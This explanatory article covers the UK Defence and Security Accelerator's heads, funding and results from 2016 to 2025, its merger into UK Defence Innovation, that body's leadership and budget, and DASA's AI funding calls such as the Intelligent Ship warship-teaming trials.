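# Leaders of the UK Defence and Security Accelerator and UK Defence Innovation

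## The Defence and Security Accelerator and its heads, 2016–2025

The Defence and Security Accelerator (DASA) was a small organisation inside the UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) that looked for inventions in private firms and universities and paid to develop them. It opened in December 2016 and ran until 1 July 2025, when the MOD merged it into a larger body, UK Defence Innovation. Four people headed it, two of them as stand-ins. None had a large fund of their own to spend on inventions. Other parts of government supplied most of the money and made most of the decisions about what to back.

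The plan for an accelerator dates from the Strategic Defence and Security Review of 2015. Ministers wanted a body that would help companies, allies and universities "turn ideas into innovative equipment and services faster", a phrase repeated in DASA's strategy for 2021–24, *Innovation for a Safer Future* (2021). They also wanted it to support economic growth through exports and by helping small firms enter the market. The main complaint was that the UK moved too slowly. Lucy Mason, DASA's first permanent head, told Swinscow-Hall (2018), in *Security and defence innovation in White City*, that a government report of 2015 had found the UK too slow to respond as technology changed the threats against it.

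DASA grew out of an existing scheme, the Centre for Defence Enterprise, and the accounts in DASA's *Annual Report 2018* (2018) still include £382,000 for the changeover. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the MOD's research laboratory, hosted DASA, which had its main office at Dstl's Porton Down site, advertised its jobs under Dstl's name and drew on Dstl's scientists to judge proposals. Its remit extended well beyond the armed forces, and the Home Office, the Department for Transport and the police could all bring it problems to solve.

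Inventors applied to DASA through its funding calls. In a themed competition, a government customer set a problem and usually supplied the money, and DASA took proposals for a fixed period, often in more than one phase. The Open Call ran all year, with several assessment dates, and let inventors propose their own ideas. An Innovation Focus Area was a request for proposals on a specific problem within a cycle of the Open Call (DASA, 2025). Under each route, DASA normally paid the full cost of the project, took no shares in the company and let it keep the intellectual property.

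DASA's *Defence and Security Accelerator funded contracts* for January to March 2024 and the matching lists for the next two quarters record £20.0 million in awards. Themed competitions received most of this, at £13.7 million, followed by the Open Call at £3.2 million and Innovation Focus Areas at £1.2 million. DASA allocated the rest after its main funding meetings.

### Who held the money, and who chose

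Unlike a typical commercial accelerator, DASA had no fund to invest in start-ups in return for shares. Anita Friend, who headed it for more than half its life, told Civil Service World that customers came to DASA with a problem and the money to pay for an answer. DASA turned the problem into a call for bids. Assessors drawn from a pool of nearly 900 government experts then judged whether each bid was desirable, technically feasible and viable in practice. The customer, rather than Friend, made the final decision on which bids to fund and how much risk to take.

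Friend defended this arrangement by arguing that paying makes a customer ask whether it really needs the thing, and gives it "skin in the game" afterwards. That is reasonable, but it depends on who the customer is, and in 2018/19, the year before Friend arrived, most of the money came from people who commissioned research. DASA spent £22.4 million on projects that year. According to the accounts in its *Annual Review 2018* (2019), £12.7 million of this came from the MOD's Chief Scientific Adviser, who paid for research. The front-line commands, the parts of the armed forces that would have to use much of what DASA found, supplied £0.2 million, or about 1%.

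The head controlled DASA's staff, the design of its calls, its regional advisers, called Innovation Partners, and the range of services offered to customers. Running all this cost £3.9 million in 2017/18 and £6.4 million in 2018/19. The head also had a letter of delegation, which senior officials use to hand down authority, and spoke for DASA in public.

Official sources describe the head's reporting line differently. In the official job description in Friend's government biography, *Anita Friend*, the head reports to a director at Dstl and to an "Accelerator Development Board". DASA's 2018/19 review, however, places it in the MOD's Defence Innovation Directorate, under the Director Defence Innovation, a job Clare Cameron had recently taken and John Ridge later held. The directorate answered to the Deputy Chief of Defence Staff for military capability. The most likely explanation is that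 Dstl managed the head as a member of its staff while the MOD directed the work.

DASA also set up a governance board in January 2018, which met every quarter to hold the head to account. Its first members came from the Home Office, the Department for Transport, the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, Dstl and several MOD offices. Many of these bodies were DASA's customers, so they paid for the competitions and also supervised the person who ran them.

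The rule about money loosened a little from 2021. DASA led a joint bid that won £20 million from the Treasury for an Open Call on security problems, and secured another £32.6 million over four years for loans and other help to small firms. This money gave the head more freedom to decide what DASA should offer, though its 2024–26 strategy still stated that DASA did not operate its own fund.

### Solly and Mason, 2016–2019

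Rob Solly launched DASA and served as its interim head for about three months while also running Dstl's analysis division. He had joined Dstl's predecessor in 1992 and, according to the official biography *Rob Solly*, had led analysis that contributed to the 2015 defence review, which called for an accelerator. During his time as interim head, DASA opened the £6 million Enduring Challenge, a forerunner of the Open Call, and ran its first competition with money from the MOD's new £800 million Innovation Fund.

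The MOD named Solly's successor on International Women's Day, 8 March 2017, in DASA's *Dr Lucy Mason appointed Head of the Defence and Security Accelerator*. Mason's appointment took effect on 21 March. She came from the Home Office, where she had led the science and technology strand of a review of counter-terrorism strategy. Before joining the civil service in 2009 she had managed risk for Thames Valley Police, and her doctorate, as *Dr Lucy Mason* records, is in archaeological science. (The government's website now lists both Mason and Solly as former "Deputy Director of UKDI (Find & Grow)". UK Defence Innovation did not exist in their time, so the site has apparently applied a later name for the post to everyone who held it.)

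DASA grew during Mason's two and a half years as head, from 12 staff to 36 in the first year and around 50 in the second. From January 2018 it based its Innovation Partners in the regions, so that a small company in Devon or Northern Ireland would have someone nearby to ask, and later that year it opened an office on Imperial College's White City campus in London. It ran its first competitions directly for the Army and the Royal Navy. DASA also tried to work quickly. After the terrorist attacks of 2017, it scoped and launched a competition on protecting crowds in eight weeks. A trial of one-page proposals drew 199 ideas in ten weeks, and DASA invited full bids for 60% of them.

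Mason argued publicly for supporting a wide range of projects. In *DASA Download*, on DASA's second anniversary, Mason (2018) wrote that she often said "let a thousand flowers bloom", and gave as examples a portable assault bridge made from ladder sections and a study of whiskers as an aid to underwater navigation. By then DASA had put over £42 million into 278 projects. Mason wanted to change the culture of defence and bring in people who had never worked with it.

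In her interview with Swinscow-Hall, Mason said the need for security clearance put inventors off more than it should, and she blamed government for explaining its problems badly. She had noticed a strong ethical reluctance among academics to work on defence. She called this "absolutely a decision for the individual" but pointed to the emergency workers and soldiers whose lives such inventions save. Asked which technologies mattered most for security, she named cyber, human augmentation and synthetic biology. She did not name artificial intelligence, although DASA had already helped to run an AI hackathon.

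Mason also put the Open Call's success rate at one in five. In its first year DASA had funded 28 of about 200 proposals, or 14%, so either the rate rose during 2018 or she rounded it up.

Mason left in the summer of 2019. That July, Brown published the announcement of her successor on the trade site Defence Online. In it, Cameron thanked her for helping DASA provide more than £58 million to suppliers.

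### Friend and Caldwell, 2019–2025

Anita Friend became head of the accelerator in September 2019. She had begun in social research in the private sector, then spent most of her civil service career working on emergencies. She was head of risk assessment at the Cabinet Office, and during six years at the Home Office she led a team working to reduce the risk of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive attacks. She also worked on the response to the 2018 Novichok poisonings.

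Friend's first annual review reads as a correction to the thousand flowers approach. DASA (2020) wrote that it had spent three years increasing the number of its competitions and services and would now emphasise the effect of its projects. The review drew several lessons, including that most of what DASA funded was immature and would take years to reach service, that projects lose momentum unless their eventual users take the lead, and that small firms often cannot pay for a prototype without some certainty of a sale. Friend's team also proposed making each competition's sponsor and potential user accountable for what happened to the results. The change of direction began under Mason, whose last review included a plan to track inventions into service.

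Friend had been in the job for six months when the pandemic began. In late March 2020 DASA launched a call for faster ways to clean ambulances. It received more than 200 ideas within a week and had scientists at Porton Down test twelve of them. The Welsh Ambulance Service adopted one. DASA told this story more often than any other, but the details vary between accounts. Friend told Civil Service World that the project took ten days and that some methods cut cleaning time from an hour to ten minutes. The 2021–24 strategy gives 33 days for the search and trials. In its review for 2021–22, DASA (2022) gave a figure of six weeks and reported a cut in cleaning time from over two hours to under twenty minutes.

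Friend went on maternity leave in July 2020, and Andrew Caldwell took over as interim head. Caldwell had started at British Steel and moved to Dstl in 1997. According to *Andrew Caldwell*, his official biography, he had since run scientific advice in the MOD's science directorate and worked as a deputy director for the Government Chief Scientific Adviser. The main product of his year was the 2021–24 strategy, which DASA published on 4 May 2021 with a foreword in his and Friend's names. It kept to the direction Friend had set, but it also aimed to raise the value of the competitions DASA handled from £40 million to £60 million a year, which is hard to reconcile with a turn away from volume. DASA's later totals suggest it missed that target. Its cumulative funding rose by about £105 million between March 2022 and the end of 2024, or between £38 million and £52 million a year, depending on when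 DASA made the later count.

The strategy gives Caldwell's term as July 2020 to August 2021, but the end date was still only planned when the strategy was published. Caldwell signed the next annual review as interim head in August 2021 (DASA, 2021). The following review quotes Friend as head on a partnership that DASA joined in September 2021 with a Boeing-led programme for start-ups, so Friend must have returned at the end of August or in September. Friend later signed the annual review of December 2022, the strategy of December 2024 and a report on business growth in May 2025, none of which mentions another acting head.

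In Friend's second spell, DASA spent more effort on the companies behind the inventions. It offered them help in finding investors and loans of £100,000 to £1 million for products close to market, at 7.4% interest when the scheme opened in 2021. It also took on the UK site of a NATO programme for start-ups. Friend spoke to Civil Service World about the companies that never apply. She said that officials talk in terms only long-standing suppliers understand, and that many outsiders think defence is all about weapons and security means a "Big Brother" state. Mason had answered the same reluctance with a moral case for the work, but Friend treated it more as a failure of communication, which government could fix by describing its needs better.

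By December 2024 DASA was asking for a "fundamental shift" in how government works with industry and universities. Its new strategy covered only two years because the government was in the middle of another defence review. The main proposal was a series of pilot competitions in which DASA would find an assured route into service for the winners before designing the competition. In proposing this, DASA came close to admitting that, after eight years, its ordinary competitions had no such route.

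### The sums, and what reached service

The following totals come from DASA's reviews and strategies. The averages are simple divisions and do not show how widely awards varied. Mason spoke of typical Open Call grants of around £100,000 and of several awards near £1 million.

| Period | Funding awarded | Proposals funded | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017/18 | £19.2 million | 155 | £124,000 |
| 2018/19 | £36.8 million | 226 | £163,000 |
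| 2019/20 | £42.8 million | 245 | £175,000 |
| Launch to March 2021 | £136.5 million | 843 | £162,000 |
| Launch to March 2022 | over £180 million | 1,065 | £169,000 |
| Launch to the strategy of December 2024 | £285 million | 1,519 | £188,000 |

These figures are for awards, and DASA spent the money more slowly. Of the £19.2 million awarded for 2017/18, it spent £14.8 million within the year. Defence Online (2020) reported that DASA assessed 1,172 proposals in 2019/20 and funded about a fifth of them. Small and medium-sized firms won 55% of that year's contracts.

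It is harder to say what the money bought, partly because DASA's main measure of success was the number of funded proposals "that have the potential to be exploited". A project could meet that standard without anyone ever using the result. The best evidence on use comes from a survey in the 2021–24 strategy. Suppliers answered for 226 of the 486 projects that had been finished for more than six months by December 2020. They said five were fully in use, 37 were developed and moving towards integration, and 155 were still under development. They had dropped the other 29.

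Five out of 226 is about 2%, and the suppliers of the other 260 projects did not reply. DASA added that it had not yet checked the answers with sponsors and users. The low figure is understandable, since most projects were early research, some were never meant to become equipment, and four years is a short time in defence procurement. The 29 dropped projects are more revealing, because only three had run into a technical problem. Others had found a different use, had missed out on further funding or were no longer wanted. DASA sensibly concluded that users lose interest, that many inventors cannot run a business at scale, and that it had no power to change policy or put an invention into service.

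By December 2024 the count had risen, and DASA reported that 43 of the projects it had supported were providing new or improved capabilities. That was just under 3% of the 1,519 projects it had funded, though many of the newer ones had had little time to reach use. The security Open Call had a higher rate, with over 10% of its 63 projects already in use, including an AI system that Lincolnshire Police uses to identify vulnerable people. DASA did not list the 43 projects in its strategy, or say who was using them, in what numbers or at what cost, so outsiders cannot tell which products were widely issued and which were bought only once. The ladder bridge that Mason praised had made its first military sale, to the Royal Engineers, in 2019. Software from another project, designed to track threats in live video, was later used in tomato-picking robots.

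DASA's evidence on the government's other aim, economic growth, is fuller. For DASA's *Defence and Security Accelerator Growth Impact Report 2025* (2025), the research company Beauhurst traced the 461 small and medium-sized UK firms that DASA had supported. After their DASA awards, 107 of them raised £592 million from investors, and the whole group added 1,842 jobs. Friend put these figures at the centre of her foreword. Beauhurst's analysts acknowledged that they had no comparison group of similar firms without DASA's money, so they could not show that the funding caused the growth. DASA was also picking promising companies, which might have raised money anyway. Nearly a fifth of the investment, £109 million, went to one Oxford company that makes a device for medical blood tests.

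## UK Defence Innovation and who runs it since 2025

UK Defence Innovation (UKDI) opened on 1 July 2025 with its own budget of about £400 million a year, whereas DASA never had a large budget of its own. UKDI's remit runs from finding an idea to getting it into use. Its director, John Cunningham, probably has less freedom than the budget suggests, because a larger group inside the MOD manages the money and the MOD has put two more senior officials between him and the Defence Secretary.

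### The merger

UK Defence Innovation's launch-day notice, *A new era for Defence Innovation*, lists the bodies that the MOD combined to create the organisation: DASA, the Defence Innovation Unit, Future Capability Innovation and the innovation hubs of the military commands. The Defence Innovation Unit had worked in the MOD's head office, and Future Capability Innovation had belonged to Defence Equipment and Support, the MOD's main buying organisation. The hubs looked for technology that their commands wanted.

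A week later, the trade association techUK explained in *MOD launches UK Defence Innovation and StratCom renamed* (2025) that the commands would keep their innovation hubs, but UKDI would direct and fund the hubs' work. Until then, the commands had set their own requirements before going to market. UKDI would now agree priorities with the Military Strategic Headquarters, a new staff under the Chief of the Defence Staff.

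The MOD announced a new innovation body early in 2025, in *Government to turbocharge defence innovation*, and made economic growth one of the body's core objectives. The Strategic Defence Review recommended such a body later, in June, and called for a single system to replace the existing fragmented one.

Pia Hüsch and Linus Terhorst of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, described that patchwork in RUSI's *Same, Same but Different* (2025). Innovation teams had formed in the commands, the head office, Dstl, the buying organisation and other departments, and critics thought they lacked a common direction. Projects could take five or six years from bid to delivery, and a small company might go out of business waiting for its first payment. Hüsch and Terhorst presented the US Defense Innovation Unit, founded in 2015, as the model. It aims to award prototype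 contracts in 60 to 90 days but takes 120 on average. UKDI has a similar goal for purchases in the MOD's new three-month track for commercial technology, which techUK reported UKDI would handle.

The MOD set up a Rapid Innovation Team and Regional Engagement Teams on the first day, according to its press release, *Launch of new body to harness innovative tech*. The Rapid Innovation Team would use commercially available technology to solve urgent military problems. The Regional Engagement Teams would look for small firms and university spin-outs, much as DASA's Innovation Partners had done.

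The MOD gave itself a year to make UKDI fully operational but did not say at the launch what would count as fully operational. Luke Pollard, a defence minister, repeated the July 2026 target in written answers the following October and May. The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Investment Plan* (2026), its four-year spending plan, came out on 30 June 2026 and stated that UKDI "will achieve full operating capability" the next day, but would go on maturing its "processes and ways of working". On 17 July, in UK Parliament's *Armed Forces* (2026), the MOD wrote only that it had "established" UKDI. The claim that UKDI met its target therefore rests on a forecast made the day before the deadline. UKDI was certainly working by November, when its UK Defence Innovation home page listed competitions for toxic gas detectors, optical sensors and battlefield power, although the MOD had not named the official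 who would manage UKDI until late October.

### The chain of command

UKDI is part of the National Armaments Director (NAD) Group, which the MOD formed in March 2025 to bring together procurement, science, innovation, digital services and support. The group's official page, the Ministry of Defence's *National Armaments Director Group*, lists UKDI beside Dstl in the area called National Armaments Innovation. Hüsch and Terhorst mistakenly placed UKDI under Strategic Command. The mistake is understandable, because the MOD announced UKDI's launch and Strategic Command's new name in the same press release, which quoted the general in charge of the command and nobody from UKDI. But that day's ministerial statement, UK Parliament's *Defence Reform* (2025), put UKDI in the NAD Group.

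| Post | Holder | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Defence Secretary | Dan Jarvis | Since June 2026, after John Healey resigned |
| National Armaments Director | Rupert Pearce | Since 14 October 2025, on a five-year term |
| Director General Innovation | Anthony Reeves | Named 28 October 2026, due to start that autumn |
| Director Innovation, responsible for UKDI | John Cunningham | Start date unclear; listed in post in May 2026 |
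| Deputy Director, Prove and Exploit | James Gavin | Listed in post in June 2026 |
| Deputy Director, Strategy and Assurance | Natasha Fox | Listed in post in November 2026 |
| Deputy Director, Find and Grow | Apparently Anita Friend | From the merger |

Pearce trained as a lawyer, spent 16 years at the satellite company Inmarsat, nine of them as chief executive, and then ran the energy company Highview Power. He had also been a venture partner at a technology investment firm, and the MOD singled out that experience as useful for UKDI when it announced his appointment in *National Armaments Director to drive forward defence reform and bolster national arsenal*. Innovation is a small part of his job, which also covers weapons procurement, exports, supply chains and the Defence Industrial Strategy. He oversees a single investment budget that replaced eight separate ones.

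Pearce has mostly spoken publicly about time and money. In June 2026, while the investment plan was still late, Naval Technology's *NAD chief* quoted him on the pressure in the plan's early years: "You can't fix it because you don't have the money to fix it". He said the choice was what to move and what to delay. In October he told Forces News, in *Change needed, but progress being made to procure kit for Armed Forces* (2026), that the defence industry aimed to cut the time major programmes take by two thirds.

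Cunningham's background is in the Royal Air Force and in buying weapons. According to his official biography, UK Defence Innovation's *John Cunningham*, he was a fast-jet pilot and instructor who later commanded the airfield at Camp Bastion, the British base in Afghanistan. As director of the Typhoon programme, he oversaw the upgrades that let the RAF retire its Tornado bombers in 2019. He then ran the MOD's guided weapons portfolio, where he set up its programme for directed energy weapons, such as lasers. None of DASA's heads had run a weapons programme of this size, so Cunningham brings experience of the stage at which DASA's projects tended to stall.

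Cunningham's biography does not give the date of his appointment. John Ridge was still Director of Defence Innovation on 26 October 2022, when he gave evidence to the International Relations and Defence Committee for *Defence concepts and capabilities* (2022). If Cunningham succeeded Ridge, as the titles suggest, he started after that and was already in the job when the MOD created UKDI. There is no sign that he has left, though Reeves's arrival puts a new manager above him. The biography lists his service record but includes almost nothing about what he thinks UKDI should fund.

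Gavin's team tries to get promising inventions into service. According to UK Defence Innovation's *James Gavin*, he is also head of technology transition for the whole MOD and advocates "agile" and "spiral" development, in which users receive an early version and developers improve it in stages. Fox is responsible for strategy and for checking that new technology makes a difference in operations. According to UK Defence Innovation's *Natasha Fox*, she has a doctorate in laser physics and began as an analyst at Dstl, where she worked on military communications before becoming deputy head of digital strategy for defence.

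The MOD did not announce a new job for Friend at the merger. Her old post has probably become the third deputy directorship, Find and Grow, because the government's website now gives that title to DASA's former heads. That would be a narrower job, since it covers only the early stages of UKDI's work.

### Anthony Reeves

The MOD named Reeves as its first Director General Innovation on 28 October 2026, after an external competition. EconoTimes' *UK Names Anthony Reeves to Lead National Armaments Innovation Area* (2026) reported that he would become a three-star civil servant, equivalent in rank to a lieutenant general, and join the executive committee of the NAD Group. His area has about 4,800 staff in four organisations: UKDI, Dstl, the Defence Uncrewed Systems Centre and the Defence Investment Unit, a finance team with the same initials as the old Defence Innovation Unit. He was due to start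 "this autumn", but by early December there was no public confirmation that he had.

Reeves served as an infantry officer in Northern Ireland, Bosnia, Kosovo and Sierra Leone. He later worked for Detica, PA Consulting, Microsoft and, most recently, Deloitte, where he advised on digital defence and AI strategy. "Innovation in Defence must be about mindset before toolset," he said on his appointment. This was an established theme of his, and Deloitte's profile, *Tony Reeves*, used almost the same words.

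Essays by a Tony Reeves give his views more fully. Their author is almost certainly the same man, since he too has been a soldier, a consultant and a Microsoft employee. One essay compares military AI with the machine gun. The British Army created a specialist Machine Gun Corps in 1915 and disbanded it only in 1922, so by his count it took seven years to make the weapon an ordinary part of the infantry. Reeves thinks defence is repeating the error with AI. Specialist units and innovation teams try it out, while soldiers with real problems seldom use it and large exercises take place without any automation. He wanted military academies to use automated tools in every part of training, and he wanted doctrine rewritten to match.

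Reeves will now manage several thousand of the specialists he complained about. The remedies he proposed are largely outside his new remit, which covers research, innovation and investment but not training soldiers.

Another essay is hard to reconcile with his motto. In *Transformation is Dead. Long Live AI-Powered Transformation*, Reeves argued that armed forces should deploy AI first and let it change how people work, rather than wait for their culture to change, which puts the toolset before the mindset. He also wrote that transformation without the right mindset and leadership is "an uphill battle", so he may think that leaders need the mindset and everyone else can acquire it by using the tools. In an essay written after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, he was also wary of novelty. If a ministry had to choose, he preferred spending that helps allied forces work together to buying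 new equipment.

### The £400 million and who can move it

The investment plan gives UKDI £400 million in each of the four financial years from 2026/27 to 2029/30, which adds up to the £1.6 billion that Reeves will oversee. The MOD set aside a separate £400 million for 2025/26, UKDI's first year. The plan also gives core science and technology £2.1 billion over the four years, which Reeves will "support", and rebuilding at Dstl another £580 million.

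UKDI's annual budget of £400 million is roughly eight to ten times what DASA had been awarding each year. Some of the difference is due to the merger, because UKDI also took on the work of the other teams, and the MOD did not say at the launch how much of the money was new. On 21 May 2026 Pollard (2026), in *Defence*, told Parliament that the budget would be "at least" £400 million, with an ambition for it to rise. The plan that followed less than six weeks later kept it flat until 2030. Total defence spending rises over the same period from £68.3 billion to £79.1 billion a year, so UKDI's share falls from 0.59% to 0.51%.

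A ring-fence stops officials from spending the money on something else, but it does not determine who chooses the projects. Under the plan, the NAD Group manages the ring-fence, which makes Pearce the senior official in charge of it. Reeves will oversee the money and manage UKDI, and Cunningham is responsible for UKDI. The heads of the MOD's main areas answer for their budgets to the Permanent Secretary, the department's most senior civil servant. Pearce and Reeves can therefore presumably move money between projects within the ring-fence.

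Taking money out of the innovation budget would break a public promise, but that budget looks less well protected than the one for nuclear weapons. The nuclear budget has its own accounting officer, an official personally answerable to Parliament for how the money is spent. The Ministry of Defence describes no such post for innovation. Ministers can also change the wider plan quickly. In *Defence Investment Plan*, his statement to Parliament on the day the plan was published, Jarvis said he had reprioritised £1 billion within it after about two weeks in office. He left UKDI's £400 million a year in place, and the plan makes the Defence Secretary the department's "innovation champion", with Reeves as key adviser. The MOD must report to Parliament by July 2027 on its progress and any changes to its spending, which should provide the first public check on these arrangements.

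UKDI's budget is much smaller than the total spending promised for novel technology. The Strategic Defence Review recommended that at least 10% of spending on equipment procurement go to novel technology, such as AI, autonomy and directed energy weapons. By the MOD's own classification, the investment plan meets this target in every year.

| | 2026/27 | 2027/28 | 2028/29 | 2029/30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
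| UKDI's ring-fenced budget | £400m | £400m | £400m | £400m |
| All novel technology | £2.1bn | £2.6bn | £3.1bn | £3.2bn |
| AI and autonomy, within that total | £380m | £700m | £1.2bn | £1.3bn |
| "Other", within that total | £910m | £890m | £980m | £1.1bn |
| Novel technology as a share of equipment procurement | 12% | 12% | 15% | 16% |

Even if all of UKDI's budget counted as spending on novel technology, it would be about a seventh of the £11 billion total. Most of the money will go through larger programmes that UKDI does not run.

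The total also includes a category labelled "Other", without which the share would be about 7% in the first year and 8% in the second, both below the 10% target. When an MP asked in February 2026 whether programmes that already existed in March 2025 would count towards the target, Pollard (2026), in *Defence Equipment*, referred to the forthcoming plan. But the plan sorts the spending by type of technology, not by the age of the programme, so the MOD could have met part of the target by relabelling work already under way.

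### RUSI's doubts, a year on

Hüsch and Terhorst thought UKDI would need real resources and a change of culture to do better than its predecessors. They also thought the word "umbrella" left UKDI's authority over the other innovation teams unclear.

They were cautious about resources, saying that £400 million would point to a leading role for UKDI if the money was new and dedicated to it. The MOD has since confirmed the ring-fence for four more years, which addresses whether the money is dedicated but not whether it is new. UKDI's first year was less convincing. In Resilience Media's *Five Months After Launch, UK Defence Innovation is Still Missing in Action* (2025), an anonymous "senior stakeholder" in the sector complained that the government was prevaricating and should get UKDI going urgently.

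techUK's *Survey of defence tech suppliers reveals deepening harm from investment uncertainty* reported in June 2026 that 42 of the 45 suppliers that responded were reconsidering investment or recruitment. Asked why contracts and funding had stalled, 28 blamed the late investment plan, ten cited delays to defence reform and to the appointment of senior decision-makers, and ten cited a shortage of officials to write contracts. These companies have an interest in faster spending, and their complaints concern the whole MOD, but a shortage of contract officials could still limit how much a protected budget helps small firms.

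The evidence on culture is mixed, and little of it concerns UKDI directly. Hüsch and Terhorst had argued that civil servants follow slow procedures because the system rewards them for avoiding risk. The MOD has changed some of the procedures. In April 2026 it began to match the buying process to the type of equipment, and teams have chosen at least one of its six new "commercial pathways" for more than 300 purchases. Officials are therefore using the new routes, but it is not clear from this whether the routes are faster. In June 2026 Craig Beddis, chief executive of the simulation company Hadean, told Sifted, a news site about European start-ups, that the MOD "can't match up users with real need and funding". DASA had set out to solve that problem ten years earlier. The MOD has not yet said how many UKDI contracts meet the three-month goal, which would be the obvious test of the new organisation.

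UKDI has absorbed some organisations and oversees others more loosely. DASA's competitions now run under UKDI's name, and Future Capability Innovation has also moved into UKDI. Andy McIntyre, who led Future Capability Innovation's Army and Navy portfolios, is now deputy head of Prove and Exploit, according to DSEI's *Andy McIntyre MSc*, a speaker profile for the London arms fair. The term "umbrella" better describes UKDI's relationship with the commands' own units, which survive under its direction and funding. Keeping these units may be useful. Hüsch and Terhorst warned that too much central control could harm innovation, since independent hubs waste some money but try different ideas with different companies.

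The MOD has kept creating new bodies alongside UKDI. The Defence Uncrewed Systems Centre in Swindon is a separate part of Reeves's area, and an Uncrewed Systems Taskforce works on the same technology. Taskforce RAID, which is meant to speed up the use of AI, reports to the Chief of the Defence Staff. A small company with AI software for drones could plausibly approach UKDI or any of these bodies.

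## Funding calls for artificial intelligence

DASA and UKDI have both run funding calls for artificial intelligence, most of them small and most on subjects that Dstl chose. The best documented is Intelligent Ship, a series of three competitions between 2019 and 2023 on how a warship's crew might share decision-making with AI programs. Dstl published a frank account of the first two phases, covering the project from the original problem to trials with naval officers.

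### From problem to contract

Dstl was worried about information overload on warships, where a large, highly trained crew has to combine data from many separate sources and pass it on, mostly by talking. It expected threats to get faster, the data to keep growing, and the Royal Navy to remain short of money and people. Dstl wanted designs for the 2040s that were not based on how ships work today.

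DASA's *Competition document* (2019) offered £1 million for about ten projects, each lasting six months and costing less than £100,000, with perhaps another £3 million to follow. Companies could propose aids for planning a mission, ways to combine information or manage sensors, new screens and controls, or methods of dividing work between people and machines.

DASA held a launch event on 19 June 2019 and closed the call on 23 July. It first put bids through a pass-or-fail check, which excluded any that were over the price limit or lacked a proper project plan. Government experts then assessed the rest. An internal meeting called a Decision Conference chose which bids to fund, based on the experts' views, the budget and "wider strategic considerations". Bidders could not respond to the assessors' comments.

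Nine projects shared the £1 million, according to DASA's *Revolutionary Artificial Intelligence warship contracts announced* (January 2020). In one, three companies planned to use AI in fighting fires and repairing damage on warships. Shephard Media's *Dstl to fund AI in warship damage control research programme* valued that contract alone at £1 million, but this was almost certainly the total for all nine. Each winner had to give a demonstration and write a final report. It also had to give the government a definition of how its software exchanged data, along with the rights to that definition, because Dstl planned to connect the programs in the next phase.

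That phase closed to bids in August 2020. DASA offered up to £1.5 million for one company to connect the programs and up to £250,000 for each program. Nine projects again won funding, sharing £3 million, and Naval Technology dated the awards to early November. The following January, the MOD named eight recipients, including Rolls-Royce, the engineering consultancy Frazer-Nash and Nottingham Trent University, in a release reprinted as Joint Forces News' *Intelligent Ship Phase 2* (2021). Defence Online (2021) reported that the IT company CGI, which had built the first version of the network, won the integration work. If CGI received the full £1.5 million, the other eight projects averaged about £190,000.

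### The network and its agents

Dstl called the members of the team "agents for decision-making". An agent could be an AI program, a person or a mix of the two. DASA's *Competition document* (2020) stated that the aim was for AI to make joint decisions with people as an equal, and for work to move between them as the situation changed.

The agents worked through the Intelligent Ship Artificial Intelligence Network (ISAIN). *Intelligent Ship Phase 2*, by Dstl researchers Cooke and Tate (2023), describes how it operated. Each supplier delivered its agent in a software container, a package holding everything the program needs, so that programs written in different languages could run on the same servers. An open-source tool, Apache NiFi, carried messages between agents, converting each agent's output into ISAIN's own data format and then into the format the receiving agent needed. An agent could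 also request data or a task without knowing which agent would respond.

The suppliers developed ten agents, and Dstl added SYCOIEA, a program from another of its research projects. These were some of the main ones:

| Agent | Supplier | Job |
|---|---|---|
| KNOT | Montvieux | Turns written naval orders into data that other agents can search |
| GALILEO | SeeByte | Splits a mission into tasks and allocates them |
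| AFPO | Montvieux | Predicts where ships and other objects will go, and tests plans |
| TACNAV | CGI | Navigates safely and manoeuvres for naval tasks |
| Red Mirror | DIEM Analytics | Predicts the enemy's next move |
| ACE | Rolls-Royce | Manages power and propulsion |
| IBIS | Frazer-Nash | Ranks repairs after damage |
| CIAO | Decision Lab | Recommends a choice when agents give conflicting advice |
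| SYCOIEA | CGI and two others | Assesses threats and recommends responses |

Some of these were existing products. Rolls-Royce (2021) had launched ACE, its "Artificial Chief Engineer", in 2019 and used the phase 2 money to develop it further. ACE was meant for ships with no crew, so the company had to add screens and advice for human engineers.

### What the trials found

CGI and Dstl ran four trials at Dstl's Command Lab near Portsmouth, a set of simulated warship control rooms. Dstl's military advisers played the commanding officer, the warfare officers, the officer of the watch and the engineer. In the scenario, an enemy was blockading an important strait and a British carrier group had to reopen it. Dstl used the English Channel as the strait because it had good data on the Channel.

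In the last trial, the officers worked through five runs. In some, the agents exchanged information through ISAIN, while in others each agent was a separate aid and the officers passed information between them. After each run, the officers filled in questionnaires on their workload, awareness of the situation and trust in the system.

Connecting the agents seemed to make the officers feel less rushed and may have reduced their mental effort. They also generally spoke to each other less. But in the planning and transit runs they were less aware of what was going on, and their general willingness to trust automation fell. One explanation Cooke and Tate offered is that people know less about a plan when they don't make it themselves. If so, handing over planning, which was the project's aim, itself reduced the officers' awareness.

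The evidence is thin, and Cooke and Tate called the results only "indicative". Few officers took part, they had little training on the agents, and none swapped roles. The account is also inconsistent about whether the connected runs came first or second, which matters because people improve with practice.

Other weaknesses came from the competition itself. Dstl had picked agents to show a broad range of naval jobs, so most jobs had only one agent and CIAO had little to arbitrate outside navigation. Suppliers also used different conventions for time, heading and position. In the first two trials, the officers kept checking aloud that the system was doing what it should. CGI built a dashboard to show them this, but the laboratory's servers could not run it alongside the agents in the final trial.

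DASA opened phase 3 in 2023 with £1.7 million for a single team, to run from September that year to December 2024. DASA's *The Intelligent Ship* (2023) set the new task of designing the system around its human operators from the start, concentrating on a smaller part of naval warfare, preferably air defence, and provoking more disagreement between agents. One potential bidder asked whether the earlier phases lacked a strong conclusion because the work "was a mess". The reply was that the target had been challenging and that much of the system was "designed through competition and opportunity". Any themed competition has this last weakness, because the customer has to build with whatever companies offer.

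Neither DASA nor Dstl appears to have announced a phase 3 winner or published the phase's results. Dstl hoped the work would help it specify the Navy's Future Air Dominance System and improve its guides to designing teams of people and machines. The work may have helped, but the latest public evidence is from the phase 2 trials, which were run in a laboratory on clean, simulated data.

### Four later calls

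DASA launched Sub-threshold AI in April 2023. "Sub-threshold" refers to hostile activity that falls short of the legal definition of armed conflict. According to DASA's *Using AI to Scope out the Grey Zone*, Dstl wanted programs that could spot such activity in the flow of information, work out who was behind it and why, and suggest responses. DASA would accept early research as well as prototypes, and it reserved the right to give the whole sum to one outstanding bid.

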